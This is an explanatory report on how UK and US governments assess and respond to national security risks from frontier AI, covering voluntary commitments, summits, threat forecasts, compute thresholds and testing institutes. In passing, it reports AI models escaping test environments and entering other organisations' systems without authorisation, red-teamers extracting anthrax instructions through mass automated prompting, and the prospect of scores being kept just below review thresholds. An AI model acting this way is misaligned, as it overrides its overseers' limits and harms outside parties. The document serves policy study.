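# How governments assess and respond to national security risks from advanced AI

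## The risks governments worry about and the promises companies made

Since 2023, several governments, led by the United Kingdom and the United States, have tried to find out whether the most capable AI models could help someone mount a cyberattack, build a weapon or otherwise endanger national security, and to act on what they found. Most of this work depends on the cooperation of the companies that build the models. Those companies made public promises about testing and openness before either country had a law on the subject, and much of the system still relies on those promises.

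A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developers that train these models include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A developer trains one general-purpose model on an enormous range of text and code, and customers use it for tax questions, chemistry homework and software repair. Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from the model because so much of it is also useful. The models that meet this definition change over time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records how sixteen companies defined the term at a summit in Seoul that year. Their definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" and sets no fixed size or score.

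### How a model could threaten national security

Cyberattacks are the easiest danger to picture. A model that can read a large program and find bugs that make it crash can also find bugs that let an attacker in, and then write the code to exploit them. Defenders want the same skill, so governments have not simply asked developers to remove it.

The second worry is that AI could help people make weapons. A model can explain published science, answer follow-up questions and point out where a procedure has gone wrong, and a person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon might need that help. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave help with acquiring such weapons as an example of a severe risk, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Nuclear weapons raise a similar worry,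 though making one also requires fissile material, which no model can supply.

Governments also worry that models could be stolen. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters or monitoring. In July 2023, The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) noted that much of this software could fit, compressed, on a thumb drive. Governments most fear theft by a hostile state, and developers cannot yet promise to prevent it. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety policy, cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged security against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions "currently not possible".

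The last danger is that an AI agent may go outside its instructions, even if nobody steals or misuses it. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that can take many steps without a person approving each one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper for a summit in November 2023, listed loss of control beside misuse and societal harm, though the worry was largely a forecast at that time. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

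### Evaluation, uplift and safeguards

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and record whether it finds the flaw unaided. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before customers get the model. Scoring can be difficult. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists will pass an agent that made a serious mistake while booking it.

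Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the other tools available. If two groups of novices attempt the same laboratory procedure, one with only a search engine and the other with the model as well, the uplift is the difference in their success. A model can supply a great deal of biological information and still provide little uplift, because a textbook would have been enough or because novices fail at the lab work even with good instructions. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial and still describes the results as ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models have been released by the time they finish.

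Safeguards are measures to stop a released model from giving harmful help. If a customer asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the model may refuse. If it doesn't, a separate filter that checks both questions and answers may block the reply. Developers can also monitor accounts. They usually set a capability threshold and require stricter safeguards when evaluations show that a model has reached it. Laws and government reviews also use thresholds, but may base them on computing power or company size instead.

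### The White House commitments of July 2023

A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that no law enforces. On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to carry out internal and external security testing before release and to share information across the industry and with governments and civil society, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing included red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. The companies also promised to treat model weights as core intellectual property and to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from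 Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes that the companies' promises applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so they did not cover any model already on sale.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The promise to share information with governments was similarly vague, so a company could keep it by sharing a lot or very little. The Boston Globe reported that regulators would not enforce any of the commitments, and that experts thought they already reflected the companies' existing practice. If those experts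 were right, the commitments mostly put existing practice in writing. That is a modest achievement, but it has some value because a company cannot drop a published practice as quietly as an unpublished one.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. This was an important improvement on the White House text because there was now a specific body to give that access to, the UK's new AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025).

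In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four companies had not yet given AISI the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI had no legal power to require it. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether it would move to mandatory commitments, and it answered that the agreements companies had just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

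Those agreements are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. All seven companies from the 2023 White House list signed, as did nine others: xAI, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, although China did not join the ministers' statement at the same summit. More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, when the UK government updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

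The Seoul text is far more specific than its predecessors about what a company should do if it finds a model too risky. Each signatory promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would also set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If it could not bring the risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories did not have to submit to government tests, but they did have to consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments, again as appropriate.

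Companies agreed to share information with the public unless doing so would raise risks or disproportionately expose commercial secrets. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. For most of the leading developers, that is the US government, so the clause gave British testers no specific commitment to cite. It also did not specify which details companies should share, or when. Belfield (2025) addresses that gap in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

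Enforcement relied on public embarrassment. Each company wrote its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and published an account that outsiders could criticise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median of about 18 per cent. A low grade does not prove that a company is careless, since it may do more than it writes down. But the frameworks were the main evidence the Seoul signatories offered the public.

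### The White House accord of September 2026

The next large set of promises came from a different administration. President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed his own, under which developers could volunteer their models for government vetting up to a month before release, as Newsday reported. After a summer of disclosures about agents entering systems they had no business in, he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".)

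The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023 and 2024, were not among them, although Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

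Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems unintentionally. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes their acceptance that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

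The accord is stronger than the Seoul text on auditing and weaker almost everywhere else. It requires each company to bring in an outside auditor, whereas Seoul only asked companies to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. But the accord's four layers include no threshold above which a company would withhold a model, and the reports go to the company's own board, not to a government agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply even if their auditors tested quite different things.

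Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation automatically. Those agencies can pursue a company that breaks existing law, but the accord created no new law for them to enforce. The Associated Press reported that by early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

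After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to convene the board committees by 31 January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these details. The deadlines let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, provided the company or the White House discloses it, but not whether the audit is any good.

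### What a voluntary promise is worth

The best argument for relying on company promises is speed. Seven companies made commitments in July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than eight months old and Congress had passed no law regulating AI. Promises are also quick to revise as the technology changes, and the people who write them know the models better than legislators do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the 2026 accord to NPR on roughly these grounds, saying it leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

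Companies' voluntary promises can gain legal weight over time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish such frameworks. Government decisions can also be reversed. Trump's order of June 2026 revived a form of the safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

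Against this stands the plain fact that a company may withdraw, and that until it does nobody can compel it to show its evidence.

Independent firms evaluate models for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted in November 2026. An outsider who suspects a broken promise therefore has to rely on what the company chose to publish. Sometimes the promise itself is not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described an August meeting between the White House and the leading developers on a voluntary framework whose text stayed confidential. In September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

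Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing its own promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

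According to its published explanation, Anthropic had expected a model to cross a capability threshold visibly, and the evidence then to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the tests left a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the protections required at the higher levels looked impossible for one company to build alone, especially security against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but it judged that this would defeat the purpose and rewrote the policy instead.

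The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public but not hard commitments, and Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Outsiders may well learn more from these reports than from the old policy. However, the new version drops the advance promise to stop. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regarded the change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

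Anthropic's old policy did make it build filters against chemical and biological misuse, and the company activated the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. But by its own account, it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and it gave up the pledge before reaching the levels where safeguards would cost too much and require help from others. This is a problem for governments that rely on such promises, because they most need companies to keep them when doing so is expensive. In Seoul, Anthropic and fifteen other companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The agreement lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. Whether the new policy still satisfies the promise is debatable, and the signatories appointed nobody to decide.

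### Timeline of the main government actions

- **21 July 2023:** The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The UK hosts the Bletchley summit; the UK and the US announce AI safety institutes.
- **21 May 2024:** The UK and South Korea announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
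- **February 2025:** The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 2026:** The US government issues an export-control order on frontier AI.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and six company leaders sign the White House accord.
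- **Autumn 2026:** The US renames CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- **3 December 2026:** The White House announces dates for carrying out the accord.

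## Deciding which AI capabilities endanger national security

A government that wants to test frontier models has to decide what to test them for. Officials can start by naming an attacker and a harm. They then identify which part of the attack currently holds the attacker back and assess whether a model would get the attacker past it. Finally, they set the threshold at which somebody has to act, for instance by reviewing the model before its release.

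Suppose a criminal with few technical skills wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. He needs a way into the network, software that encrypts the files, and a way to spread it to the other computers. Other criminals will rent him the software, so a model that writes it changes little. But if his phishing emails are so clumsy that nobody falls for them, a model that writes good ones removes his main obstacle. A foreign intelligence service already employs people who write well, so the model helps it much less with the same attack.

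The second step is the hardest to get right. Officials can study thousands of cyberattacks, but very few people have ever tried to build a biological weapon, so any explanation of what stopped everyone else is partly guesswork.

### How officials have assessed the threat

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created in 2018, mostly identified potential attackers and the harms they could cause. Its final report, published in March 2021, named chiefly rival states as the attackers and listed disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves and engineered pathogens as the harms. The report came out twenty months before ChatGPT and dealt mainly with what states would build for themselves, and much less with what a company might sell to the public. It therefore offers little guidance on which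 abilities of a commercial model to test.

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, British officials addressed commercial models in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. They expected digital risks such as fraud and hacking to be the most likely and to do the most harm up to 2025. In their view, a model could assemble the knowledge for a chemical, biological or radiological attack, but the attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing. The officials thought these barriers had been falling and that AI could lower them faster. They still judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" impede terrorists who wanted to use AI for a sophisticated physical attack.

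"Almost certainly" here means a probability of at least 95 per cent. It is the top of a fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a "remote chance" is at most 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" is 10 to 20, "unlikely" 25 to 35, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. Readers can therefore score the forecasts later. The assessments did not bind ministers, however, and *Frontier AI*, a companion discussion paper from the UK government, opens with a notice that it does not represent government policy.

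The US Department of Homeland Security concluded in a 2024 report, required by President Biden's Executive Order 14110, that AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks for people at every level of skill. It also warned that gaps in existing US rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. This warning suggests that if AI makes the knowledge needed for an attack easier to get, governments can strengthen other barriers, for example by requiring suppliers to check who is ordering dangerous materials. Such checks work whichever model an attacker uses, including one whose developer refuses to cooperate.

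The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published the most systematic public assessment in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* divided attackers into three groups and rated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

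| Stage of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
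| Spreading through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices gain most from AI in phishing, where they lack skill, and gain nothing when they have to move around inside a network. The analysts thought a model could produce malware that evades current filters only if it was trained on good examples, and that only highly capable states might have enough of them. The assessment stops short of the fourth step, as it sets no rating at which a developer or a minister should act. Its ratings are also expert judgements that an outsider cannot recalculate.

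The NCSC's view of the obstacles had changed by May 2025, when *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open models instead of building their own. The analysts expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to find software flaws and ways to exploit them. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time, so security depended heavily on how fast system owners could install fixes. The analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI tools for defence by 2027, and they expected a divide between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not.

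In June 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). On 3 November the agency told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on such infrastructure within two years, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the state best placed to mount one. The agency also judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack on infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade body techUK, gives this last judgement as only "likely", which on the official scale means a probability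 of 55 to 75 per cent rather than 80 to 90.

### How the predictions fared

In October 2023, British officials called it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Their forecast looked about 18 months ahead and, on the public evidence, was right, but only narrowly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at a few key decisions.

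They also expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. This has proved largely right for cyberattacks. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, an attack on a public-facing application, or an attack on a remote-access service. But investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, so they may have missed some cases.

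Officials estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that open models would overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. That didn't happen, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close in January 2025 with its open model R1.

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years, is much harder to evaluate. Its analysts proposed treating a rise in the number, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, and the published counts are hard to reconcile. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, whereas Horne had spoken earlier in 2026 of four a week, or about 200 a year. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, and neither isolates AI's contribution.

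The 2025 forecast about software flaws has partly come true. Horne said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Defenders may be fixing the flaws before attackers can exploit them, or the rise may still be coming.

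Another forecast from 2025 looks less reliable. The NCSC thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would stay involved. The testing accidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems may not count as "advanced" attacks, but they make it harder to assume that an attack needs a skilled person at every stage.

Some of the officials' 2023 forecasts could hardly have been wrong, such as that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. Nor can a single event disprove a forecast that gave it a 25 to 35 per cent chance, because events with those odds should happen about three times in ten. The officials got the direction of change broadly right. But their forecasts covered only 18 months to two and a half years, and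 within that time they revised their view of what holds attackers back. Any threshold based on such an assessment will need revising about as often.

### Computing power, capability and revenue

Governments have mainly used three kinds of threshold. The simplest is the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a later California law used the same number. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous.

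The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers in the weights file, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads. For each token, every active parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out a correction. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

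For a model with 49 billion active parameters, the sum is:

- 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations per token
- 10^26 ÷ 294 billion ≈ 340 trillion tokens

Developers that publish the size of their training sets usually report tens of trillions of tokens. Training this model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold with the same amount of text would require about 560 billion active parameters. The formula leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Later training can add many operations, but it would have to raise the total about elevenfold to reach the threshold.

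A model trained with less computing power than a threshold of 10^26 operations can still be very capable. DeepSeek's V3, on which the company built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Better training data and methods let developers get more capability from each operation. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers without counting the computing power used to train the large one. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses a larger number of capable models each year.

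A computing-power threshold for new training runs also misses what attackers do with a model after its release. Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Retraining usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so the threshold would not flag it.

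A capability threshold avoids these problems because it applies to what a model can do. Officials might set it at the point where a model can find and exploit a serious flaw in well-defended software without help. This is much closer to the four-step method, since the test can measure whether the model overcomes the obstacle that holds the attacker back. But the model must exist before anyone can test it, and by then somebody can steal it. The result also depends on which tests officials choose and how hard the testers try.

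Revenue is the weakest indicator of danger because it reveals nothing about the model. A revenue threshold does spare small companies from duties they cannot afford, and accountants can verify whether a company meets it. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer below either threshold is exempt from them. A small company with an efficient model could fall below both.

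Compute and revenue are useful for deciding which companies must report to the government, because officials can apply them early and with little effort. But they are poor grounds for deciding that a model is safe to release. To decide that, a government needs to measure the model's capabilities, which requires someone to choose how to measure them.

### The classified threshold of Executive Order 14409

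President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a capability threshold that the public cannot see. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian federal networks) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can then volunteer it for early government review.

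The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model beyond the secret threshold, which the agencies had to settle by 1 August 2026. The paper adds that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the agencies drew the criteria too narrowly. Because the criteria are secret, the public cannot check whether they are too narrow.

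There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A published set of hacking tests would show attackers which techniques the government considers important and which models are worth stealing. Developers could also train a model to do well on the published tasks, or keep its score just below the threshold to avoid a review, and the score would then be a poor measure of its ability. The case for hiding everything else is weaker, because the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the level of harm it has in mind without releasing the tasks. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outsiders may learn more than the public.

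Critics also object to who makes the decision. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order itself is less clear. The three agencies develop the tests together, and the order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult CISA and White House officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. But even on the narrowest reading, everyone the director must consult works for the executive branch. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so it has its own interest in early access to a model that is good at hacking.

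Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. She names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity: a national security centre at the non-profit MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that outside assessors have checked. Liu accepts that the extra stage would take time and money but thinks both would be manageable.

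The proposal deals with developers' influence better than with the government's. Every such centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses and is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The assessors could still catch technical errors, Liu's main concern, but they might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its threshold is wrong.

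A centre with a different sponsor would be freer to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* outlines a Commerce Department centre that would, among other things, measure and evaluate AI models. It would have fewer ties to the NSA but would need to obtain the secure facilities and security clearances that the four existing centres have.

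## Building a government body that can test models

A government that wants to measure what frontier models can do needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for the developers. It also has to decide who employs the testers, who sees their results and whether they can compel developers to act. Britain and the United States announced their testing bodies in the same week of November 2023. Both countries put the testers inside a ministry, and neither gave them any power over developers. The bodies' positions within government explain little of how differently they developed. Three years later, Britain's AISI was advising the Prime Minister on the pace of AI development, while the American CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

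### AISI's staff, money and change of name

In the spring of 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, traces the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to a meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him the pace of development surprised even them. He announced AISI at the Bletchley summit in November, and the taskforce became its core. The government's founding paper for AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better, and AISI was to supply the evidence.

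Ministers could set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) without an Act of Parliament because it was a new part of a ministry. It still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This let it start quickly, but it had to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Below its senior leaders it pays up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join, The New York Times reported. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Two years later it had more than 100 technical researchers.

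Hiring from the industry creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. The company was then worth a small fraction of the $900 billion that, according to The New York Times, it might soon reach. Staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the Mint opinion column *AI oversight*. These agreements reassure companies that hand over unreleased models, but they limit what a worried tester can say in public.

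A testing body needs a lot of computing power as well as staff. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AISI reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two national programmes. Other researchers also use those machines, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing AISI gets.

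The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Mint reports £240 million from the government in 2025, and The New York Times reports £360 million in all. These larger sums probably cover several years, since £240 million would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, alongside money for biosecurity and cyber defence. It does not say what period the £120 million covers. Spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year, a rise of about 60 per cent.

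AISI's remit narrowed when it was renamed in February 2025. Ten days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised AISI's closer ties to defence, arguing that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into the military systems that use them.

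The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The founding paper had already included both safety and security in the institute's scope, and Kyle's letter still listed the danger that models could cause harm on their own, not only through misuse. AISI continues to study whether models behave as intended and how people can control them if they don't.

### CAISI's mission and budget

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign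 models. Both countries had moved their testers towards national security within four months of each other. The American body changed its name again in autumn 2026 to match the President's preference for the term "super intelligence".

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Estimates of how much more Britain's AISI receives vary. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, which would make its budget nearly nine times CAISI's.

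| Date | Body | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI | More than 30 technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| 2025 | AISI | £240 million from the government, probably for several years | Mint |
| May 2026 | AISI | Pay of up to £145,000 below senior leaders | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | AISI | £66 million per financial year; more than 100 technical staff; priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing | AI Security Institute |
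| October 2026 | AISI | A further £120 million, period not given | HM Treasury |
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | CAISI | $10 million a year | FedScoop |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | Transformer |
| July 2026 | CAISI | $20 million a year proposed in a House bill | FedScoop |

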